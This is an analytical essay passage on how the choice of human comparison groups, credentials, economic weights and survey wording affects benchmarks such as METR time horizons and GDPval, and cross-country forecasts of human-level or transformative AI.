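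### Two engineers and one task

One of METR's tasks, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes people about 56 minutes. Suppose an engineer who taught herself to program in Kumasi, Ghana, and another who went to a famous university each finish it in exactly 56 minutes, and their scripts work equally well. METR would record 56 minutes whether it timed either or both, so the degree adds nothing to the measurement once an evaluator knows the time and the result.

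The degree could still help an employer, mainly when other evidence is scarce, because one task is a noisy sample of what an engineer can do. Suppose that graduates of famous universities average 110 on some scale of engineering skill, self-taught engineers average 100, and luck accounts for half of the variation in task scores within each group. If the two engineers both score 120 on the task, the best estimate of each engineer's skill is halfway between her score and her group's average, or 115 for the graduate and 110 for the self-taught engineer. If they both averaged 120 over twenty tasks, luck would account for only about 5% of the variation, and the estimates would be 119.5 and 119, so the degree would make little difference.

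METR wants to know how long the task takes, so it doesn't need to estimate either engineer's general skill. If self-taught engineers were slower on average, leaving them out would shorten t and lower every system's time horizon, which could also shift forecasts. But that effect would depend on how long the engineers took, which METR could learn only by timing some of them.

### Why evaluators still use credentials

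Evaluators have to choose people before they know how those people will perform. They can check a degree or a former employer in a few minutes, and choosing the wrong person is expensive. An expert attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour. At that hourly rate, a failed eight-hour attempt would cost about $950 in pay. At METR, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and a lack of expertise was one reason for the failures.

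Credentials also predict skill to some extent. The gap between 65% and 34% on GPQA is large, and an evaluator looking for people who can answer its chemistry questions would do far better recruiting chemists with doctorates than advertising for anyone interested in chemistry.

A selective group also sets a demanding standard. A system that outperforms strong researchers would probably outperform weaker ones at the same tasks, so critics can't easily dismiss the result by saying the human participants were weak. For some questions, a narrow group is the right one. Jaffe and Sherburn want to inform forecasts of how quickly AI could automate research at the leading AI companies, so people who have worked at such companies are the natural comparison, even if they don't resemble the rest of the world.

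This convincingly defends how Jaffe and Sherburn chose their experts, but it gives much less support to calling a system "human-level" because it beat them. A demanding standard can also be less cautious in a safety test, since a dangerous system could look harmless when compared with an exceptionally strong group of experts.

### What a credential can hide

Degrees with similar names can represent different training. A British PhD usually takes three or four years and consists mostly of research, while an American one often takes five or six and begins with taught courses. Russia has two research degrees. Foreign universities generally treat the Candidate of Sciences as equivalent to a PhD, while the Doctor of Sciences is a higher degree that scientists usually earn later in their careers. An evaluator who advertised for "doctors of science" in Moscow might therefore recruit much more senior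 people than one who advertised for PhDs in Boston.

Admission to a famous university depends on money, schooling and country of birth as well as skill. University rankings can add further bias. The Shanghai ranking, one of the best known, gives 30% of its weight to Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals won by a university's alumni and staff, which have little to do with how well its graduates fix software. The Indian Institutes of Technology have long been outside its top 100, although they select students through the JEE, one of the world's most competitive examinations. Kwa and colleagues do not say which ranking they used. They also use the top-100 figure to describe their participants, not as a condition for taking part, so it may have had little effect on whom they recruited.

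A narrow sample can also hide how much people differ. Romero and colleagues call METR's human sample "very specific" and, like any other, biased. Even within that sample, the differences are large. In METR (2026), one of the study's main authors estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. Kwa and colleagues found that the times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On such a curve, a 25% difference between the two means implies that about one attempt in seven takes more than twice the typical time, and another one in seven less than half. The same author adds that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's participants. We can't tell from a selective sample how long less selected engineers would take. Jaffe and Sherburn also found a large variance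 among their experts, which disappears when only the best attempt counts.

Knowing a project seems to matter much more than having gone to a particular university. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions got full marks. There were only a few problems, and the maintainers may also have been better engineers. But a sixteenfold difference is hard to explain by general skill alone when most of the contractors had attended top universities.

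Fluency in English could also affect how long people take, especially on short tasks. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose a native English speaker spends half of a ten-minute task reading. Someone equally skilled who reads English two-thirds as fast would need 12.5 minutes, or 25% longer. On an eight-hour task with the same instructions, the extra two and a half minutes would add about 0.5%.

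In TasteVal, the experts had to describe every experiment in writing, and an automated monitor rejected some descriptions, mostly for leaving out too much. Even in the best expert attempts at each task, it rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per attempt, compared with fewer than one for Opus 5.5. Weaker English could have made writing the descriptions harder for some experts, but rejected descriptions used up no computing time, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time.

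## Economic value and the industrial revolution as the standard for transformative AI

Examinations and expert baselines compare an AI system with people, whereas definitions of transformative AI compare its effects with events in history. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term to help decide which kinds of AI deserved its attention. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the bar at a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

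- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages.
- It could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Under either version, a system could qualify without consciousness or many ordinary human abilities, as long as its effects were large enough. This avoids most disputes about intelligence, but anyone applying the definitions still has to decide what the industrial revolution did and how to count work.

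### How large the change has to be

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, writes that most people who encounter the definition imagine something too small, perhaps because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". His longer essay, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, gives figures for the scale of change he has in mind. World output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 prices) from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialization, but by 2000 the world average was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

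Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divide transformative AI into three levels. All three require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
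| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, with radical changes in measures of progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

AI that mattered as much as electricity would count as transformative under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not under Karnofsky's, which corresponds to the highest level in theirs. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give very different dates for "transformative AI" because they define it differently.

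### Whose industrial revolution

Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830. Other countries industrialized later, often under much worse conditions. Life expectancy in Europe began rising sharply in the nineteenth century, but in India the sustained rise began only around the 1920s.

India's manufacturing declined before modern industry developed there. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900, while Britain's rose from 2% to about 19%. Part of India's fall reflects growth elsewhere, but cheap British cloth also put many Indian spinners and weavers out of work. British workers gained little at first too. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

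The long-run data also cover some places better than others. Two of Muehlhauser's six measures, energy use and war-making capacity, come from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated them only for the "cores" of Western and Eastern civilization. Muehlhauser guesses that energy use for the whole world would have risen less steeply. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also plot Morris's war-making scores but label them a global average. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or trust anywhere.

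None of this casts much doubt on whether the industrial revolution was transformative. No country today has a lower life expectancy than the longest-lived countries had in 1800. The choice of country matters more for when the change happened and whether it was welcome. In 1830, a Lancashire mill owner and an unemployed Bengali weaver could have agreed that an enormous change was happening but disagreed about whether it was good. Karnofsky's definition is compatible with both views because it requires the transition to be significant but doesn't require it to be good.

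### A threshold for world growth

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put numbers on the comparison with the industrial revolution. She noted that annual growth in world output rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, she counted AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable.

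Because world output is a sum, a few large economies can meet such a threshold without the others. Suppose that output grew by 50% in one year in the United States and China, and by an ordinary 3% everywhere else. At market exchange rates the two produce about 43% of world output, so the world economy would grow by about 23%. But economists often compare countries at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The two countries' share is then only about 34%, and world growth would be about 19%, just short of the threshold.

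This example is probably too simple, since growth that fast in two huge economies would affect their trading partners. The choice of exchange rate would also stop mattering if growth kept accelerating. But a world growth rate alone can't show how many people live in economies that AI has transformed.

### Which work counts

Karnofsky's second route, through jobs and wages, resembles several definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe a related proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. In his "Economic Turing Test", an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the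 employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his idea of measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Surveys of AI researchers have used similar wording. Nilsson took his sample jobs from America's Job Bank, an American website for vacancies. His list in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (2008) runs from maids and farm workers to paralegals, so it is much less biased towards office work than many later tests. But because the jobs came from advertised vacancies, the list leaves out people who farm their own family's land.

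The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that probably no single person could pass them all.

To say whether AI does "most" work, someone has to add up different kinds of work, such as driving, nursing and accounting. If aᵢ is the fraction of work of type i that AI can do, its share of all work is

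S = Σ wᵢaᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. "Economically valuable" suggests using market prices as weights, so that wᵢ is the amount people spend on work of type i divided by the amount they spend on all work. Someone who looks after her own grandchildren then adds nothing to the total, because nobody pays her. If she and a neighbour paid each other to mind the children, the same care would count.

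The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated in 2018 that people in 64 countries spent 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care work, equivalent to two billion people working eight-hour days. Women did about three-quarters of it. An economist could include this work in measures of output by giving it a price, but the result would depend heavily on the price chosen. At the minimum wage, the ILO valued it at only 9% of world output, far less than its share of the hours people work.

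National accountants count the food that subsistence farmers grow for their own families as part of a country's output, at an estimated price, but not the work of cooking it. A definition based on wages omits both.

### One AI system in two economies

Even for paid work, the same AI system can do most of the work in one country and much less than half in another. Suppose a system can do 90% of office work and 10% of physical work. Office work makes up 60% of all work in country C and 25% in country D.

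| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Office work that AI can do, as a share of all work | 54% | 22.5% |
| Physical work that AI can do, as a share of all work | 4% | 7.5% |
| Total | 58% | 30% |

If "most work" means more than half, this system is an AGI in C but not in D. Better office software alone wouldn't change that, because a system that did all office work would still reach only 32.5% in D. To pass 50% there, it would also have to do more than a third of physical work, which probably means much better robots. When two countries differ only in the pass mark on a single test, a fast-improving system soon passes in both. In this case, the system could count as an AGI in C years before it does in D if robots improve more slowly than software.

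The verdict in D also depends on whether its statisticians count workers or wages. Suppose the 25% refers to workers, and office workers earn four times as much as everyone else. They would then receive 57% of all wages, and the system could do 56% of the work by value. Karnofsky's definition uses "and/or", so meeting either count is enough, which makes it easier to satisfy than a definition that requires both.

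AI can also change prices. If competition cuts the price of everything the system does in C by 90%, while the price of human work and the amount of each kind of work stay the same, the system's share of the work by value falls from 58% to 12%. Karnofsky avoids this problem by fixing the comparison to the jobs and wages of 2016. OpenAI's charter doesn't give a date for valuing work.

The work people do varies widely between countries. By ILO estimates, agriculture employs more than half of workers in low-income countries and about 3% in high-income ones. A 2025 ILO study by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues found that 34% of workers in high-income countries were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Exposure means AI could do or help with some of a job's tasks, so these figures are not estimates of the share of work AI could take over.

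Gmyrek and colleagues drew their tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations and surveyed 1,640 workers. Their index gives an occupation the same exposure everywhere, even if bookkeepers in Warsaw use spreadsheets and some in rural Malawi use paper. The index may therefore understate the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work is GDPval, which takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built it in three steps:

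1. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector they chose about five occupations that pay the most in total wages and are "predominantly digital", meaning that at least 60% of their tasks are digital after weighting for importance and frequency. GPT-4o decided which tasks were digital. This produced 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
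3. They had professionals in those occupations write 30 tasks for each, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320.

The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and their past employers include Goldman Sachs, the US Air Force and BBC News. Their tasks take an expert about seven hours. Other experts score a model by comparing its work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

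Using another country's data would change which sectors pass the first step. Agriculture produces only about 1% of US output, so it misses the 5% cut-off, but it produces about a third of Ethiopia's. An Ethiopian GDPval would include agriculture, but the second step would exclude nearly all its workers because their work isn't digital. The restriction to digital work therefore excludes more of the world's workers than the use of American data does. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe GDPval as a first version that covers only self-contained knowledge work.

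The tasks may be less culturally specific than the occupations. One task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, requires an audio technician to produce a stage plan showing where a five-piece touring band will put its microphones and loudspeakers, and a sound engineer in Lagos could use the same plan.

Wages also influence the score less than the name suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues used them to choose occupations, but the 220 tasks they graded include five from each occupation, so a concierge's work counts as much as a software developer's. In their first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. This doesn't mean that it could do 47.6% of American work by value. Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time.

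OpenAI's updated results put the best model at roughly 74%. For the newest models, Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks but compares the models' answers with one another and calculates Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, effectively tied with Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The reference point is now DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model rated 1600, instead of an American professional. Under the usual Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead over DeepSeek means winning about 82% of comparisons. These ratings don't measure how often today's models beat people, but given the earlier 74%, the models probably do so on most GDPval tasks.

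That would still fall short of doing most office work. GDPval gives the model all the context it needs in one prompt, and leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, unwritten know-how or a company's own software. Models do less well on some tests of longer computer work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows that run across several business applications. This score measures the model's success at the tasks without comparing it to people, so it isn't directly comparable to a GDPval score.

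### Coffee in an unfamiliar house

Making a cup of coffee is a hard case for all these standards. The test goes back to a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak doubted that anyone would build a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. MIRI traces the "average American house" in the test to a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and others. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel co-wrote, gives a more detailed version that requires only "a typical house or apartment". The robot must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

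A typical house in Ohio might have a drip machine. In Addis Ababa, the host might roast green beans over coals, grind them by hand and boil the coffee in a clay pot. If a robot succeeded in 90% of homes in Ohio and 20% in Addis Ababa, its result would depend on which homes the testers chose. Adams and colleagues reduce this problem by emphasising learning. They think most 10-year-olds could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week's practice in a variety of them. A robot that succeeded after the same practice in both places would give much better evidence of general ability than one that relied on a database of American coffee makers.

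Adams and colleagues call the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's employment test. But most people who make coffee at home are not paid for it, so the task would have a weight of zero if tasks were weighted by market price. It should still count, because a robot that could find its way around strangers' kitchens and handle their cups could probably learn a great deal of paid work in hotels and care homes. A task's price is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn about a machine from its performance on that task.

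### The case for an economic standard

Economic definitions have an advantage over those based on mental tests, because people can see whether employers give work to machines, wages fall or output grows. They can do this without a theory of intelligence, or evidence that a test measures the same ability in people and machines. Foresight Institute's *AI* points out that a definition based on human jobs at least settles when AI will have a major economic impact. A bookkeeper in Nairobi who loses her job to software has reason to care, whether or not psychologists consider the software intelligent. The effects also cross borders. A new vaccine or weapon matters to people in countries that had no part in developing it.

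Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complex social, engineering and scientific questions to purely economic measures. This is a strong objection to making economic value the goal of AI research, since a company pursuing that goal has little reason to build anything for people who can't pay. It is a weaker objection to using economic value to track how AI affects jobs, because a government can count lost jobs without thinking that only paid work is worth doing.

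The more serious difficulty is that figures on growth and adoption show the effects of AI late. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Nilsson ran into a version of this problem and eventually asked only whether machines could do a job, not whether they had replaced anyone. People who want a warning before the effects arrive have to test abilities in advance, which still means choosing tasks and weights. They could make the weights less American by publishing a separate score for each occupation, so that a statistician in country D could combine the scores using D's own employment figures. However, GDPval has no scores for the jobs that most of D's workers do.

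## What the choice of standard does to forecasts in different countries

If a standard for human-level AI depends on whose abilities and work it describes, people in different countries might expect human-level AI at very different times. The best-known evidence that they do is a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for researchers with a first degree from Asia and 74 for those with one from North America. For China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, it was 28 and 76 years.

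Forecasts like these have tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had expected too little progress. But the surveys still help explain why people give different dates.

### Whether the gap held up

Later surveys found a gap in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America. When Zhang and colleagues added features of the survey to their statistical model, only the framing of the question remained a significant predictor. Region may still have made a difference, since a real effect can easily miss significance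 in a sample of under 300.

The largest survey in the series, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) adds that the difference between Asia and North America was significant in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 11-year gap can't be compared directly with the earlier 44-year gap, because "everyone else" includes Europeans, whose forecasts in 2016 fell between those of the Asian and North American groups. But 11 years was still a large difference, since the overall forecast had shrunk to 24 years. AI Impacts, which runs the series, listed no later survey on its blog in January 2026.

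The 2016 survey also asked about particular jobs, and most of the gaps for those were much smaller. The table gives the number of years until machines have a 50% chance of being able to do each job better and more cheaply than people.

| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
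| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations. If the regions had their usual shares, about 30 of them were from Asia and 25 from North America, so the figures are noisy. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the group from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but to replace AI researchers only in 109 years. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap that large suggests that the 30-year figure doesn't reflect a settled view of what machines would be able to do.

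### Views from China

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, conclude that Chinese scholars may expect "Strong AI" somewhat later than scholars elsewhere. Their survey collected 1,032 responses in mid-2021, partly through the social network WeChat. About 29% of the participants were AI scholars or developers. The most popular date for Strong AI was 2050, and the second most popular was "after 2120".

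Zeng and Sun's comparison doesn't support this. They compare the 89% of participants who chose some date, including "after 2120", with a survey by Toby Walsh in which AI experts gave 2109 and robotics experts 2118. Walsh's years are typical estimates of when machines would have a 90% chance of reaching the standard, whereas the Chinese figure is the share of people who didn't rule out Strong AI. The standards also differ. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh asked about computers that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Zeng and Sun asked about AI that matches people in every respect, and their "Strong AI" also covers superintelligence.

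Zeng and Sun's reference point is also unusual in including animals. They describe AGI as the human level of "autonomous" intelligence, the ability to adapt to challenges in one's surroundings, which animals have to different degrees. They asked 63 participants with academic honours which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. About 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and 5% the human. A chatbot that writes good essays but can't find its way around a kitchen might rank low on this scale. In 2025 Zeng still thought AGI was far off, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025).

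The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and the full phrase is also used for "general-purpose AI", which in European law covers models that are already on sale. When China's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, some English-speaking readers took it to mean human-level machines, though it could equally have meant systems like ChatGPT. A survey that did not define the term could therefore get very early forecasts from people who think such systems already exist.

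In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt that AI would rapidly improve itself. A professor from China described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented". But several participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, so the contrast may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Chinese scientists' doubts that language models alone will lead to general AI and notes that some American experts share them.

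### Concepts, expectations and samples

The Chinese word for AGI can't explain the gap in the 2016 survey, because the question defined HLMI in full and the respondents had all published at English-language conferences. They may still have pictured different things when they read "every task". If so, respondents from different regions should have agreed more closely about specific jobs. They did agree about truck drivers, but North Americans expected the automation of retail sales to take twice as long. Perhaps someone who had studied in Shanghai pictured a shop where customers already paid by phone. Still, a difference in concepts seems unlikely to account for most of the 44-year gap.

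A real difference in expectations fits the 2023 survey better than general optimism does. The typical respondent with a first degree from Asia gave extremely good outcomes from HLMI a 15% chance, compared with 10% among North Americans, but also gave human extinction a 10% chance, compared with 5%. Optimism would have raised only the first estimate, while expecting AI to become powerful sooner could raise both. But people who expect faster progress should also forecast shorter times to automation for all jobs, by roughly similar proportions, and the 2016 forecasts for truck drivers and AI researchers hardly differ between Asia and North America. With so few respondents, that similarity could be due to chance.

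Past accuracy does little to show which group's expectations are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later.

Uneven response rates are an unlikely cause. In 2016, people with first degrees from Asia made up 31% of respondents and 34% of a sample of those who didn't reply. The bigger problem is who was eligible. Grace and colleagues classified people by where they took their first degree, and many of the Asian group had since moved abroad. Someone who leaves Chengdu for a doctorate in machine learning in California probably expects more from AI than the average computer scientist who stays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are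 optimistic about AI. Such a bias would also explain why the "Asian" researchers in these surveys sound so different from the sceptics in China.

The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in expectations within an unusual group, and the vagueness of the question may have widened it.

### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys show that wording can change forecasts by decades even without any difference in nationality. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it was at least 69 years later.

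| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have reminded people how much a job involves. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines could do the work.

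A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a fixed chance. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance in 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the 11-year gap between Asia and everywhere else in the same survey.

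Yet researchers' forecasts barely changed when surveys used easier standards. The 2016 survey required machines to do every task. The 2019 survey used a much easier standard, which required them to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues got a date of 2060 for the 2019 survey and, using the same method, 2058 for the 2016 survey. Walsh asked only for most professions, and AI experts still gave 2061. The samples and years differ, but an easier standard should have produced earlier dates. Respondents may have been dating a general idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the definition. If so, replacing American workers with Indian ones in the definition would hardly change their answers either, and surveys like these are a poor way to find out how much the choice of reference population matters.

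### SAT mathematics and a model Ferrari

Forecasting sites have to be more exact, because someone must eventually decide whether the event has happened. On the site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for a single system, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human
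- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human test takers on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The SAT condition is the most obviously American, and it is norm-referenced, so its pass mark depends on who takes the test (in 2016 it was 600). Winograd schemas would need rewriting for a language like Japanese, which often omits pronouns. The Turing test depends on the judges, and a system that fools English-speaking judges in English might not fool Hausa-speaking judges in Hausa.

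A system has to meet all the conditions, so the date depends only on the one it meets last. OpenAI reported an SAT mathematics score of 700 for GPT-4 in March 2023, well above the pass mark, although training on so much of the internet may have violated the rule about past papers. If the question had used the mathematics paper of China's gaokao instead, models would probably have met the condition a year or more later, since they were still doing badly on it in 2024. The final date would have been the same, because the question was still open in late 2025, when forecasters expected it to resolve in October 2027.

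One bettor in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same event, gave Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system as reasons to bet against it. This is one person's view, but neither obstacle has much to do with American culture.

A second Metaculus question has harder conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from its instructions, write programs, and answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every MMLU subject. In late 2025 the forecasters' median date for this question was June 2033, more than five years later than for the easier one.

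MMLU's Western content is unlikely to delay the forecast date much. But the requirement to do well in every subject could have been a real obstacle if the list had included Armenian history, because GPT-4o was weaker on local history than on world history. Assembling the model Ferrari is difficult for a robot in any country, even though the car is a foreign luxury to most of the world.

The question can be settled without anyone running all the tests. A credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, is enough. In a close case, these three people's judgment could affect the outcome more than the SAT does.

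### How far slower workers move the date

The effect of a different reference population is easiest to calculate for time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long their tasks take people. Suppose that the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months. After T months it is

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

and it reaches a target H after

T = D × log₂(H/h₀)

METR times skilled professionals. Suppose that workers in another country take k times as long on every task. An AI system still succeeds at the same tasks, but each one now counts as k times longer, so today's horizon becomes k × h₀. The new waiting time is

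T′ = D × log₂(H/(k × h₀)) = T − D × log₂(k)

The forecast date therefore moves earlier by log₂(k) doubling times, however distant the target is. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026 it estimated a little over four months (rounded to four in the table) for models released since 2023.

| Other workers take | Doublings | Shift if D is 7 months | Shift if D is 4 months |
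|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | 0.32 | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |
| Twice as long | 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 times as long | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 18 times as long | 4.2 | 29 months | 17 months |

The last two rows use the range that METR found when it compared contractors with the people who maintained its software. Even the largest of these differences moves the date by less than two and a half years. The regional gap in the 2023 survey was 11 years. To move the date that far at the seven-month rate, one country's workers would have to take more than 400,000 times as long as another's.

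This is probably the best argument that the choice of people is a harmless convention, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that growth stays exponential. If progress slowed, each doubling would take longer and the same k would move the date further. The second is that k is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose the other workers are as fast at one-minute tasks, fall steadily behind as tasks get longer, and take twice as long at 16 hours. On their scale, the horizon would then double every 6.4 months instead of every seven. If it stands at 16 hours on METR's scale, a forecast of when it will reach 160 hours moves by about eight and a half months instead of seven.

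The choice of workers doesn't change the forecast if the target is a particular piece of work, such as rewriting a hospital's booking software. Using slower workers raises the measured length of that job and today's horizon by the same factor, so the effects cancel out.

### When one local task can delay the date

A standard that requires every task behaves very differently. If machines master task i at time Tᵢ, they meet the standard at

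T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose machines can do 99 of 100 tasks by 2030. The last task is interpreting Kata Kolok, a sign language that developed in a single village in Bali, and nobody records enough of it to train a model until 2050. Machines would then meet a standard of all 100 tasks in 2050, or might never meet it if nobody recorded enough. A forecaster who had never heard of Kata Kolok would say 2030. Under a standard of more than 90% of tasks, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, that forecaster and one who knew about Kata Kolok would give the same date.

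A machine that could learn the language from the villagers, as a child does, wouldn't need the recordings. If AI becomes good at learning new tasks from little experience, local tasks may delay the date by only weeks. The delay could be long only if machines remain much worse than people at learning this way, but then it would be reasonable to doubt that they had reached human level.

People's views on which task will be automated last may also depend on the work they know. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, the researchers' own kind of work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. People in other occupations, such as midwives or shepherds, might have answered differently.

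The survey also excluded any aspect of a job in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. People in different countries may disagree about which jobs have such aspects. A robot has given sermons at Kodaiji temple in Kyoto since 2019, while many churches would insist on a human priest.

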